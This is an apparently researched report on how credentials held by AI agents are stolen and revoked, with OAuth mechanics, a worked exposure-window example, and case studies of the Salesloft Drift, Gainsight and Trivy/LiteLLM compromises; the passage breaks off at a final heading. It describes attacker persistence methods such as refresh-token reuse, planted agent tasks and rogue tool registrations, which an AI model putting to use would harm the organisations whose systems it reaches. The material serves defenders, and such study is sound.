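# Stolen credentials in AI agent systems and how revocation ends an attacker's access

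## How agents hold credentials and what revoking them means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out in other systems. It may read mail, query a database or open a support ticket. The other systems accept its requests because the agent presents a credential, such as a password, key or token. A credential is any secret that a system accepts as proof of who is calling or what the caller may do. Many agent credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A thief who copies one can act in the agent's place without tampering with the agent or its language model.

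Revocation means making a credential invalid before it expires. With agents, this usually takes more than one step because an agent tends to hold several credentials, some of them can produce others, and a revocation does not reach every service at the same moment. These gaps give an attacker persistence, the ability to keep or regain access after the first theft, even after defenders respond.

Most of the mechanisms for handling agents' credentials come from OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard for giving an application limited access to someone's account. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) finds the OAuth family adequate for agents that work inside one organisation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely adopted way of connecting models to tools, uses OAuth 2.1, the successor to OAuth 2.0.

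### From consent to request

Before OAuth, a sales manager who wanted an agent to read her mailbox and edit her company's customer database would have given it her passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords this way. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and got broader access than it needed. The user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it.

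OAuth puts a separate server between the user and the application. Hardt calls it the authorization server, but this report uses the shorter term "issuer".

1. The agent sends the manager's browser to the mail provider's issuer. She logs in there, with her password and a second factor, and approves a stated scope such as "read mail". The agent never receives the password.
2. The issuer records her permission. This record is the grant. It sends her browser back to the agent with a short-lived authorization code.
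3. The agent presents the code together with its own client secret, and receives an access token and, in most cases, a refresh token.
4. The agent attaches the access token to every request. The mail server checks it and returns the mail.
5. When the access token expires, usually after minutes or hours, the agent exchanges the refresh token for a new one. Nobody logs in again.

The database has its own issuer, so the manager repeats the same steps there. The agent ends up with two grants and four tokens. It may also hold a static API key, a fixed secret that someone pasted into its configuration. A thief would gain something different from each of these.

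| Point in the chain | What a thief could copy | What the copy permits |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The manager's password | New logins as the manager, if the thief can also pass the second factor |
| Code exchange | The authorization code | One exchange for tokens, within minutes, and normally only with the agent's client secret |
| Request | An access token | Whatever its scope allows, until it expires |
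| Renewal | A refresh token | New access tokens across the whole grant, until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it |
| Agent's configuration | A static API key | Everything the key's account may do, often with no end date |
| Issuer | The signing key | Valid tokens of the thief's own making, for any user the issuer serves |

The refresh token is the token most worth stealing from an agent because it represents the full scope of the client's access, as the January 2025 security guidance from the IETF, the body that publishes the OAuth standards, points out. If the application runs on a server and can keep a secret (OAuth calls this a confidential client), the issuer accepts the refresh token only from that application, so the thief also needs the client secret. If an agent platform keeps both in one store, a thief who gets into that store can take both.

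For applications that cannot keep a secret, such as desktop programs, the IETF requires the issuer either to bind the refresh token to one installation of the program or to replace the token at every use and cancel the old one. With the second method, if the thief and the real application both try to renew, one of them will present a cancelled token. The issuer cannot tell which party is the thief, so it revokes the current token, and the real application has to ask the user for consent again. But if the real application sits idle, the thief can keep renewing undetected.

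The chain often continues past the agent. Many agents reach their tools through a tool gateway, a server that checks the agent's permissions and forwards its requests. South notes that MCP does not yet fully standardise how such a server proves its identity to the system behind it, and that developers often write their own solution. In our example, the gateway rather than the agent may hold the database token, perhaps alongside the tokens of many other users.

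The agent may also hand part of the job to a sub-agent, such as one that only looks up customer records. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program trades one token for another for this purpose. Under delegation, as South describes it, the new token names both the user who gave the authority and the agent that uses it. Under impersonation, the request looks as if the user had sent it. Existing specifications provide the basic mechanisms, but McGuinness (2026) argues in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that they give no consistent way to record who acts for whom.

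At each hop in a delegation chain, the new token should be narrower than the old one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, reports that the common failure is for permission at the end of the chain to be broader, longer-lasting or harder to attribute than what the user granted at the start. For example, a lookup sub-agent may inherit the right to edit. Every hop also adds a credential and another place an attacker could copy one from.

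### Why a new password does not help

Changing the password after a break-in may do nothing against a stolen token. The issuer checks the password only once, at login. After that, access depends on the tokens, and the mail server never receives a password. This follows from Hardt's goal of making an application's access independent of the user's password.

The IETF guidance permits issuers to revoke refresh tokens when a user changes her password or logs out, but does not require it. According to a table Microsoft publishes, its identity service revokes refresh tokens that came from a password login when the user changes her password. Tokens from a passwordless login remain valid, as do any held by confidential clients. A hosted agent would normally be a confidential client.

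A second login factor has the same limit. It stops someone who knows the password from logging in, but a refresh token comes from a login that has already been completed. In its guide to revoking a user's access, Microsoft describes renewal as a silent process in which the application exchanges the refresh token for a new access token. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, re-evaluates its policies at each renewal, so disabling the account stops further renewals. Whether access tokens already issued keep working depends on how each service checks them.

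### Two ways of checking a token

A service can check whether each token is still valid by sending it back to the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardises this exchange. The service posts the token, and the issuer runs every check that applies to it, including expiry and revocation. The reply contains an "active" field set to true or false. It can also include an active token's scope, user and expiry time, but it should give no further information about an inactive token, including why it is inactive.

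The alternative is for the service to check the token without contacting the issuer. The token contains the user, the scope and the expiry time, followed by a digital signature that the issuer made with its signing key. The service verifies the signature with the matching public key, which it fetched earlier, then reads the expiry time and decides whether to accept the token. This saves a round trip on every request and keeps working when the issuer is down. The saving is larger for agents, such as South's example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds.

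Revoking a signed token does not change the token itself. Its signature still verifies and its expiry time has not passed, so the service keeps accepting it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) offers two remedies. The issuer can notify the service through an additional channel, for which no standard existed at the time (newer protocols carry such messages between organisations). Alternatively, it can issue access tokens that expire soon enough to make waiting tolerable.

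In practice, the difference between the two methods shrinks because Richer allows a service to store the issuer's answer and reuse it. A service that keeps answers for ten minutes may accept a revoked token for ten minutes, just as it could with a signed token that has ten minutes left. Richer forbids keeping an answer past the token's stated expiry but otherwise leaves the period to the designer. Highly sensitive services can turn off storage, but this increases network traffic.

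According to *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defenders can revoke refresh tokens in Microsoft 365 but not access tokens, which remain valid until they expire, by default after one hour. Microsoft describes an exception that the guidance omits, which is that applications supporting a feature called continuous access evaluation can refuse a revoked access token in near real time. Other applications continue to accept the token until it expires.

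When services check tokens locally, a stolen signing key is worse than a stolen token. The thief can sign new tokens that pass the check, and the issuer has no record of them to revoke. The issuer has to retire the key, which also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it.

### What the standard revocation request does

Lodderstedt and colleagues also define the basic request an application makes to give up a token. The application sends the token and its own client credentials to the issuer, which checks that the token belongs to that application and then invalidates it. Issuers must support this request for refresh tokens, but supporting it for access tokens is only recommended.

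When a token is revoked, the issuer largely decides which related tokens are revoked with it. An issuer that revokes a refresh token should also revoke the access tokens under the same grant, if it can revoke access tokens at all. An issuer that revokes an access token may also revoke its refresh token, but is not required to. A defender who starts from a suspicious request in a log can trace it to an access token. If the defender revokes only that token, a thief with the refresh token can immediately get a new access token.

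The issuer answers a revocation request with the same success code whether it has just revoked the token or does not recognise the string, because the token is unusable either way. So a responder who submits an outdated token by mistake gets a success code while the thief's token keeps working.

Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the specification mainly for users who log out, switch identity or uninstall an application. They write that in general it "does not intend to provide countermeasures against token theft and abuse". A revocation request requires the application's credentials, so the sales manager cannot make it herself. She can revoke the grant at the issuer, a route that the specification mentions but does not define. Revocation is different from rotation, which replaces a credential with a new one and protects only if someone also revokes the old one.

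### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the theft of a credential until every system refuses it. For a thief who can renew, it has three parts:

*W* = *D* + *C* + *P*

*D* is the time to detect the theft, *C* is the time to decide what to do, and *P* is the time for the revocation to reach every service. If the thief cannot renew the credential, it may expire before the revocation takes effect, so the window is the smaller of its remaining lifetime *L* and *D* + *C* + *P*.

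In this hypothetical example, access tokens for the mailbox and the database both last 60 minutes. The mail service checks each token with its issuer and caches the result for 5 minutes. The database verifies token signatures locally. At 09:00, a thief copies everything in the agent's credential store, including client secrets.

The first alert comes at 15:00. The security team spends an hour and a half working out which agent is affected, who owns it and which jobs will stop, then revokes both refresh tokens at 16:30. The mail issuer also cancels the matching access tokens, so the mail service refuses the thief by 16:35. The database still accepts the access token the thief obtained by renewing at 16:29, because its signature is valid until 17:29. The window lasts until the slowest service shuts the thief out, so it is 8 hours 29 minutes, made up of 6 hours before the alert, 1 hour 30 minutes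 from the alert to revocation, and 59 minutes from revocation until the database token expires.

If the thief had copied only one database access token with 40 minutes left on it, their access would have ended when the token expired at 09:40, more than five hours before anyone noticed the theft.

Shortening the life of access tokens from 60 minutes to 10 would cut that second window to 10 minutes at most. It would shorten the first by only 50 minutes, while raising the alert at noon would shorten it by three hours. When a thief holds a refresh token, detection and decision therefore take up most of the window, and the choice between local and issuer-side checking affects only the end. The length of the window is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a thief who works at an agent's speed can do a great deal in 40 minutes.

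### Derived access and the capability set

The example assumes that the thief spent the day only reading and editing. A thief who planned ahead would also have set up derived access, which is obtained with a stolen credential but works without it. The thief can then keep access after the stolen token's exposure window closes.

A familiar form is the application's own session. Microsoft explains that a user who signs in to a web application through Entra ID receives two session tokens, one from Entra ID and one from the application. Entra ID cannot directly revoke the application's token, and some applications never send the user back to Entra ID while that token is valid. Agent systems also have other forms.

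An agent system creates tokens for its sub-agents in normal operation. The standard revocation request revokes tokens issued under the same grant. If a sub-agent got its token from another organisation's issuer, that issuer keeps a separate record and needs a separate revocation request. Some newer formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder of a token derive a narrower one without contacting the issuer. This makes delegation convenient, but South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved, because there is no clear and immediate way to revoke a chain of tokens made offline when a user withdraws the main agent's access.

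An older problem is that a thief may be able to use the stolen credential to create new accounts. A new user in the customer database, for example, has its own password, which still works after the stolen credential is revoked. The thief may also be able to register a new client application. MCP relied on a scheme that let any client register with a server and obtain credentials, with no link to a real developer or organisation. South objects that this leaves large numbers of anonymous clients. A thief's registration would be hard to pick out among them.

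Queued tasks are more specific to agents. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey agents that keep records between sessions, including lists of open tasks and conditions that trigger an action. They warn that a harmful record, written during one ordinary interaction, can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. A task that a thief adds to the sales agent's list will run under the agent's own credentials, including the new ones that defenders issue after the theft. They also found that the 435 works in their corpus focus more on storing and retrieving such records than on governing or removing them, so a defender cannot count on having good tools to remove a planted task.

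A webhook is a standing instruction to a service to send data to a given address whenever some event occurs, such as a change to a customer record. Because the service sends the data, the recipient presents no token that could be revoked. To stop the data, someone has to find the webhook and delete it.

Finally, tool registrations are entries in the list of tools an agent may call. Surapani and colleagues describe how an agent approved to read a calendar can later gain access to email or payments without anyone deploying new code, because its tool list grew. They recommend requiring a new approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes its description. Without that approval, a tool that a thief has registered stays on the list even after all credentials are rotated, and the agent may keep sending it data.

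In each of these cases, the defenders can revoke the stolen token correctly and still leave a way in. This is the reason to invalidate the whole capability set. A capability is permission to do a particular thing to a particular resource, held in a form that can be used or passed on. The capability set is everything an agent, or a thief in its place, can do at a given moment with the credentials and grants it holds. For the sales agent, it includes both grants and their tokens, the API key, any gateway session, the sub-agent's token, and anything the thief has added since 09:00.

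Two recent works argue that organisations need to manage more than an agent's credentials. Surapani and colleagues want inventories to extend from credentials to "capability graphs", which record the tools an agent can call, the data that can influence it, the sub-agents it can create and the person accountable for it. They also separate suspending an agent from retiring it, so that cutting off its access does not destroy the records an investigator needs. South stresses removing a compromised agent's identity, because a revoked identity may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, and wants a deletion signal sent to all of those systems.

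Invalidating the whole set stops the agent's legitimate work along with the thief's, so a team that is unsure whether a theft took place will hesitate, which lengthens the time to decide. No single record lists the whole set either. The mail issuer has a record of its own grant, the database issuer has a record of another, and neither has a record of the webhook. One group of designs is meant to avoid this problem by attaching a version number, called an epoch, to permissions, so that a single change invalidates all of them.

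Any such design depends on the organisation knowing that the agent exists. Surapani and colleagues use the term "shadow agent" for an agent that can call tools but that nobody in the organisation has registered. It may run on a shared key or on a grant that an employee approved and forgot, and the systems it calls may receive only a generic key that can't be traced to an agent or an owner.

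## The 2025 theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and turn them into sales leads. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, bought it in 2024. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Drift is typically integrated with a customer's other systems, including Salesforce, a cloud service where companies keep their contacts, deals and support cases. In August 2025, thieves used tokens taken from Drift to reach organisations' Salesforce data without having to break into the organisations themselves. *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* (Konthalapally, 2025) puts the number of organisations affected at more than 700.

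An administrator at each customer logged in to Salesforce and authorised Drift, much as the sales manager did in the earlier example. Drift then held the resulting tokens in its own cloud environment so that it could work when nobody was logged in. Because hundreds of companies connected Drift this way, one vendor held working credentials for all of them. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the thieves also took valid tokens for Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, among other services.

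### From a code repository to customers' tokens

Salesloft published the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated the theft, on its *Trust Center*, a page for security notices. The thieves had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where its developers store code, from March to June 2025. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically. The guest user or the workflows could have given the thieves derived access, though Salesloft does not describe how the thieves used them.

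Mandiant's closing summary adds that the thieves searched for secrets using personal access tokens, which let a program act as a GitHub user. They also copied secrets that Salesloft's software kept in environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. They then got into Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the customers' OAuth tokens. Salesloft has not given the date of that step. When the findings came out, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the thieves first got into the GitHub account.

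According to Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thieves exported large volumes of data from Salesforce customers from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 9 August they also used tokens from a separate integration, Drift Email, to open mailboxes in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active tokens connecting Drift to Salesforce. Google confirmed the theft of the Drift Email tokens on 28 August.

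The thieves' identity is uncertain. Larsen told Krebs on Security that no compelling evidence connected them to ShinyHunters, an extortion group that had been tricking employees into connecting a malicious application to Salesforce. Microsoft (2026) later included both campaigns in a series whose methods are commonly associated with ShinyHunters.

### How the thieves stayed in unnoticed

Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company that used Drift on its website, gives the most detailed record from a victim. The thieves first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August at 22:14 UTC. They were active again on 13 and 14 August, then returned on 16 and 17 August after nearly 48 hours away. An access token would have expired during those gaps, so the thieves probably renewed theirs with a refresh token. Cloudflare mentions only "a stolen credential", but Konthalapally lists refresh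 tokens among the stolen material, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both access and refresh tokens.

Renewing the tokens would normally also have required Drift's client secret. Salesloft has not disclosed whether the thieves had it, but it may have been among the secrets they copied from environment variables. To keep the thieves out, Salesloft later replaced all the client keys it managed centrally.

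To most security tools, the thieves' requests looked like Drift's normal activity, because they came through an application the customer had approved and used permissions the customer had granted. Microsoft found that such activity often produced none of the usual sign-in anomalies, such as a login from an unfamiliar place, because no person was signing in. Reading customer records in bulk is also normal for software that synchronises them. At Cloudflare, the thieves looked up Salesforce's limits on API requests, which Cloudflare believes helped them avoid detection. After the main export, they deleted the job that had performed it, but Cloudflare reconstructed their actions from the remaining logs.

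The thieves' requests did come from different internet addresses than Drift's. Salesloft told its integration partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, and that they should treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect. The thieves used rented cloud servers and Tor, an anonymising network. A customer that had restricted the Drift connection to the known addresses would probably have blocked them. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions for all connections between companies.

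### Revocation came after the main export

Salesloft reported detecting the problem on 20 August and revoked the Salesforce connections the same day. The first known use of the tokens was on 8 August, so detection took at least 12 days, while deciding on and carrying out the revocation took less than a day. The true exposure window was longer because it began before the first known use.

By 20 August, the main export had been over for two days, and the export from Cloudflare for three. The thieves spent most of their time at Cloudflare preparing. They counted records, studied how support staff handled cases and checked the size of the case table. On 17 August, they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. An alert during the preceding days could have prevented this bulk copy, although the thieves had already taken some case data on 13 August. After the export,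 even faster revocation could not have recovered the data.

The revocation stopped the thieves from using those tokens to steal newer records. Cloudflare saw no activity from them after 17 August, but the tokens still worked then, so the lack of activity doesn't show that the revocation drove them out. They may already have had what they wanted.

### Secrets in the stolen records

Larsen and colleagues judged that the thieves mainly wanted to collect credentials. After exporting the data, they searched it for AWS access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Support records are a good place to find these because a customer may paste a log or configuration file into a support case without noticing the key inside it. The text then stays in the supplier's Salesforce account for years.

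A key found this way gives the attacker a second route of access, independent of the grant that let Drift into Salesforce, so it keeps working after every Drift token has been revoked. Someone has to find each key, and its issuer or owner then has to revoke it separately.

Within about a day of the first known export, the thieves may already have been testing credentials harvested from Drift customers. According to Cloudflare's logs, on 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tried to verify a Cloudflare customer's API token with an open-source tool that scans data for secrets. The token was invalid. Cloudflare could not establish its source, but suggests that it may have come from another Drift customer.

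On 25 August, Cloudflare began searching the stolen case text with scanning tools its staff had written to find its own token patterns and strings random enough to be keys. They found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and rotated each as soon as they found it, finishing by 29 August. The thieves had therefore held copies for roughly nine to twelve days before rotation, or longer for any they took on 13 August. Cloudflare found no suspicious activity connected with the tokens and notified the affected customers on 2 September.

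Cloudflare could replace those tokens because it had issued them, but it could not replace an AWS key or a database password that a customer had pasted into a support case. It therefore told customers to treat anything they had shared through its support system as compromised. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, likewise urged all its customers to rotate credentials they had shared in support cases.

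The security company Sophos reported in its *Advisory* (2025) that its own Drift installation had no direct connection to Salesforce, but that 20 of its customers had limited support data in an affected system belonging to another company. Such a customer might have to replace a password because of a chat agent used by its supplier's supplier.

Cloudflare disabled the account Drift had used, revoked the client ID and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions in case the attacker could still get back in through an old session. It then disconnected every other third-party service from Salesforce and reconnected them one by one with new secrets, which it now rotates weekly.

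### What the central revocation covered

The main advantage of the action on 20 August was that it did not depend on the customers. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, three days after its Drift connection had stopped working. If each organisation had had to revoke its own tokens, Cloudflare's would have worked at least until then, and those of a less attentive company perhaps for months. Salesforce could act for everyone because all the tokens belonged to one application on its platform. Customers who wanted the chat agent back had to authorise it again.

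Salesloft told customers about the revocation six days before it publicly described the theft of data on 26 August. In its first notice, it described the revocation as a step taken "out of an abundance of caution" and asked administrators to reconnect. As Krebs on Security points out, the notice gave no indication that anyone had stolen the tokens. An administrator who followed the instructions had no reason to search old support cases for passwords.

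The first response was also too narrow. On 20 August, and again on 26 August, Salesloft told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them. Google's findings of 28 August contradicted this. Elastic, a search software company, found that its Salesforce account was untouched but one of its email accounts was exposed through Drift Email. The thieves had held the Drift Email tokens for at least 19 days when Google revoked them, eight of those days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

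Different parties had to act on each type of credential:

| Credential | Who could cut it off | When | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce, for all customers | 20 August | The exported records and any secrets in them |
| Drift Email's tokens for Google Workspace | Google, for all affected users | 28 August | Any email already copied |
| API keys that customers had given to Drift | Each customer, at the service that issued the key | After Salesloft's warning in late August | The key, until the customer acted |
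| Secrets pasted into support cases | The issuer or owner of each secret | 26 to 29 August for Cloudflare's own tokens | Any secret that nobody found or replaced |

Salesloft could invalidate OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its client keys, but it could not revoke static API keys that customers had created at other services. Each of those keys remained valid until the customer revoked it at the service where it was created.

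Salesloft asked customers on 20 August to reconnect Drift, but investigators had not yet secured the system, so the new tokens were also at risk of theft. Mandiant's closing summary dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. Salesloft has reported no theft of the new tokens, and Salesforce blocked Drift altogether on 28 August. Still, attackers may be able to steal replacement credentials if the route they used to steal the old ones remains open.

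Later on 28 August, Salesforce disabled all Salesloft integrations, not just Drift, according to Martin in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*. Salesloft's customers could no longer synchronise records between the two systems, and its deal and forecasting tools became inaccessible or showed old data. Mandiant eventually found nothing beyond limited reconnaissance in the main Salesloft application, so the wider shutdown probably did not stop any attacker. Nobody could have known that on 28 August, when the list of stolen tokens had just grown. Salesforce restored the other integrations in September, and Drift came back online on 16 September, at first without some of its connections.

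Secureworks, a Sophos company, left the thieves nothing to use because it had shut down its Drift installation and all associated integrations in April 2025, four months before the exports began.

### Old tokens in the Gainsight case

In November 2025, Salesforce again had to revoke all of a vendor's tokens, this time those of Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage their customer relationships. On 19 November, Salesforce noticed requests that carried tokens issued to Gainsight's connector but came from outside Gainsight's network, the same kind of mismatch that had marked the Drift thieves' traffic. Salesforce revoked all the connector's active tokens that day, according to Gainsight's chief technology officer, Parameswaran.

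The next day, someone claiming responsibility emailed Mandiant a file of 285 Gainsight tokens dating from October 2017 to August 2023. The thieves had tested about 250 of them in bulk on 22 October to see which still worked. According to Parameswaran, they used the valid ones from 16 to 19 November. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, gives a longer period of unauthorised access, from 23 October to 19 November. Tokens of this type stayed valid until somebody revoked or replaced them, so a copy made in 2023 could still open a customer's records two years later.

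TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* traced the Gainsight attack to the Drift theft, and Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) reports that Gainsight was a victim of that theft. The investigation did not confirm the link. Mandiant could not identify the source of the tokens, and Gainsight's logs went back only one year. Parameswaran places the original theft around August 2023, either from Gainsight or from systems outside its control. FINRA notes that the same software label appeared in both campaigns' requests, which is evidence of a shared tool but little evidence of where the tokens came from.

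Gainsight has since made its tokens renew every few hours and limited each refresh token to one use. It remains common for one vendor to hold credentials for many customers. In June 2026, an intruder got into the systems of Klue, a market intelligence company. Microsoft reports that credentials for Klue customers' Salesforce accounts were again used to search and copy their data.

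## The incomplete credential rotation behind the 2026 LiteLLM compromise

Defenders at Drift were slow to detect the theft but revoked the tokens quickly. In February 2026, the maintainers of Trivy, a security scanner, appear to have noticed a theft within about a day, but they took several days to replace their credentials, and the thieves still had access afterward. By late March, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that many AI agents use to reach language models, had also appeared.

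Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a free, open-source tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many organisations run it in their build systems, the automated services that test, package and publish each new version of a program. A build system needs credentials, such as a token for uploading packages, and any tool that runs inside it may be able to read them. An attacker who controls Trivy can therefore collect credentials from the organisations that run it.

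LiteLLM lets developers call models from many providers through one interface. A company can also run it as a central gateway for all its agents, which makes it what the security firm Integrity360 calls "a credential aggregator by design". Its configuration may contain API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, along with credentials for whole cloud platforms. According to CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026), a key for one model provider gives a thief narrower access than a cloud identity with broad permissions. The thief can use the provider key to run models at the owner's expense, but may be able to use the cloud identity to open storage and databases unrelated to AI.

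LiteLLM is also widespread, with more than 95 million downloads a month according to Integrity360. The company lists it as a component of agent frameworks such as CrewAI and OpenHands, so developers may have installed it without choosing it.

### From the first theft to LiteLLM

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the thieves exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub workflows in late February and extracted a privileged token. Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, dates the theft to 27 February and identifies the token as a personal access token for aqua-bot, the account that ran Trivy's automation. At least 33 workflows used it. Proulx concludes from the thieves' later use of the account that the token allowed changes across Aqua's open-source repositories.

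On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the theft and rotated credentials. Some credentials still worked, and at 17:43 UTC on 19 March the thieves used them to start publishing a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also altered trivy-action and setup-trivy, two components that GitHub users add to their workflows to run the scanner.

Workflows often identify a component's version by a tag, a label that the component's owner can move to different code. The thieves moved existing tags to malicious code, so workflows that had run safely for months began to run it without anyone editing them. The code collected passwords, keys and tokens, then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

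Reports differ on how many tags the thieves moved in trivy-action. Proulx gives 75 of 76, citing the security company Socket, and a passage that Aqua credits to outside partners also gives 75. Aqua's own timeline gives 76 of 77, as does its formal advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026). Aqua's figure of 76 is better because Aqua owns the repository and can read its audit log. In all these accounts, version 0.35.0 is the only tag the thieves did not move.

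Aqua's timeline also has the team containing the attack at 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but some of the malicious code stayed available for much longer. The advisory gives the times for Trivy, and LiteLLM's executives give those for LiteLLM:

| Malicious release | Available from (UTC) | Available for about |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 3 hours |
| setup-trivy | 19 March, 17:43 | 4 hours |
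| trivy-action | 19 March, 17:43 | 12 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | 22 March, 15:43 | 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:39 | 40 minutes |

About six hours after the thieves published the two images on Docker Hub, a public site for ready-to-run software images, Aqua saw that they had also made some of its internal repositories public. Aqua concluded that the thieves had regained access after the first containment.

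*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaff, reports that version 1.82.7 appeared two days later on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after, and PyPI quarantined both. LiteLLM had been running Trivy to check its own code, and it said it believed the compromise had started there, in a statement quoted in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from METU, a Turkish university. LiteLLM has not shown exactly how this happened, but the dates are consistent with its explanation. Microsoft (2026) also treats the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM as parts of one campaign, by a group that calls itself TeamPCP.

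If the thieves took LiteLLM's publishing credentials through the releases of 19 March, they held them for at least four days before using them. Aqua had published safe versions and guidance on 20 March, so LiteLLM had time to revoke the credentials and prevent its own compromise. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.83.0 came from a new build system that has isolated environments and keeps releases more separate from other work. A scanner does not need a publishing token, so a build system can run it without giving it access to one.

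### Why the March rotation failed

Aqua writes in its post that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive", so the thieves kept access through credentials that were still valid. It adds in the advisory that the rotation was not atomic. An atomic change happens all at once or not at all, but the team replaced Trivy's credentials over a few days without revoking all the old ones at once. During those days, according to the advisory, the thieves could have used a token that still worked to copy the new secrets.

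The two failures need different remedies. An incomplete rotation leaves an old credential working, and defenders can find it by comparing the credentials they replaced with those the thieves could have taken. A non-atomic rotation can give the thieves new credentials even if defenders eventually revoke every old one, and the same comparison won't detect this.

Aqua says only that the attackers may have copied new secrets, and the outside evidence does not settle whether they did. Proulx first wrote that nobody had rotated the aqua-bot token, then corrected this after another researcher, Adnan Khan, examined a scheduled job that depended on it. The job failed six times in a row between 28 February and 1 March, then worked again. Apparently the old token had stopped working and the job received a new one up to a day and a half later. The team seems to have revoked this token before replacing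 it, which is the safer order, but that protects the replacement only if the thieves have no other credential that can reach it. Proulx also found that Aqua had never replaced the 2019 key it uses to sign some Trivy packages.

The thieves also used their access to slow the response to the March attack. They deleted the GitHub discussion where users had been following the February theft. In the discussion that replaced it, 47 automated accounts posted generic praise within 12 seconds, burying the technical comments.

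### An example with three tokens

The order of revoking and replacing matters most when one stolen credential can read the place where defenders put the new ones. In this hypothetical example, a thief has copied three tokens from a build system:

- The store token reads the secret store, where build jobs fetch their credentials.
- The release token publishes new versions of the company's program.
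- The cloud token opens the company's cloud storage.

The team wants to keep builds running, so it replaces the tokens one at a time. At 09:00, it puts a new release token in the store and checks that builds still work, then revokes the old one at 09:30. It does the same for the cloud token at 10:00 and the store token at 11:00. By 11:30, all three stolen tokens are invalid and the team closes the incident.

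But the thief has been using the old store token to read the store every few minutes. They copied the new release token just after 09:00, the new cloud token just after 10:00 and the new store token just after 11:00, so they now have a complete set of working tokens.

To lock the thief out, the team has to revoke the store token first. It does this at 09:00, without issuing a replacement, and confirms that the store rejects the old token. An administrator whose own login was never exposed can then put the new release and cloud tokens in the store, where the thief can't read them. The old release and cloud tokens still work for the thief, so the team needs to revoke them quickly. Builds that depend on the store stop until the team issues a new store token.

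The atomic method is to revoke all three tokens at 09:00, before creating replacements. This stops the thief immediately but also stops all work that depends on the tokens.

| Order | What the thief can do during the change | What the thief holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replace, then revoke, one token at a time, with the store token last | Read every replacement | All three new tokens |
| The same, but revoke the old store token before adding its replacement | Read the new release and cloud tokens | Two new tokens |
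| Revoke the store token first, then replace and revoke the others | Use the old release and cloud tokens until the team revokes them | Nothing that works |
| Revoke all three together, then replace them | Nothing | Nothing that works |

The thief cannot copy a replacement credential if the team adds it after the store starts refusing every stolen credential that can read it. If the store verifies tokens locally, the team has to wait for the revoked store token to expire before adding any replacements.

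A thief may also be able to read the store indirectly by changing a build job, which has access to the secrets it uses. Aqua found that the thieves tried to use the aqua-bot account to add malicious workflows to three of its repositories, apparently to collect more credentials. Defenders should therefore revoke tokens that can change build jobs as early as those that can read the store.

On developers' machines, the malicious Trivy program installed a component that kept running in the background and checked for further code to download. If a developer entered new credentials before removing this component, the attackers might have been able to steal those too.

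The attackers' return on 22 March suggests that the team had again missed something. According to the advisory, they published the Docker Hub images with separately stolen Docker Hub credentials, without going through GitHub. Proulx lists Docker Hub credentials among the secrets that the malicious release job of 19 March could read, so that job is a likely source. Scanning the images might not have warned their users. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* explains that a scanner looks for known vulnerabilities and cannot tell whether the right party published an image.

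The project later carried out a full reset. The maintainers' closing announcement, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, written by itaysk, says that all previously issued credentials are no longer valid. The maintainers also apologise for not protecting the software's supply chain or responding as effectively as they should have.

### How many organisations lost secrets

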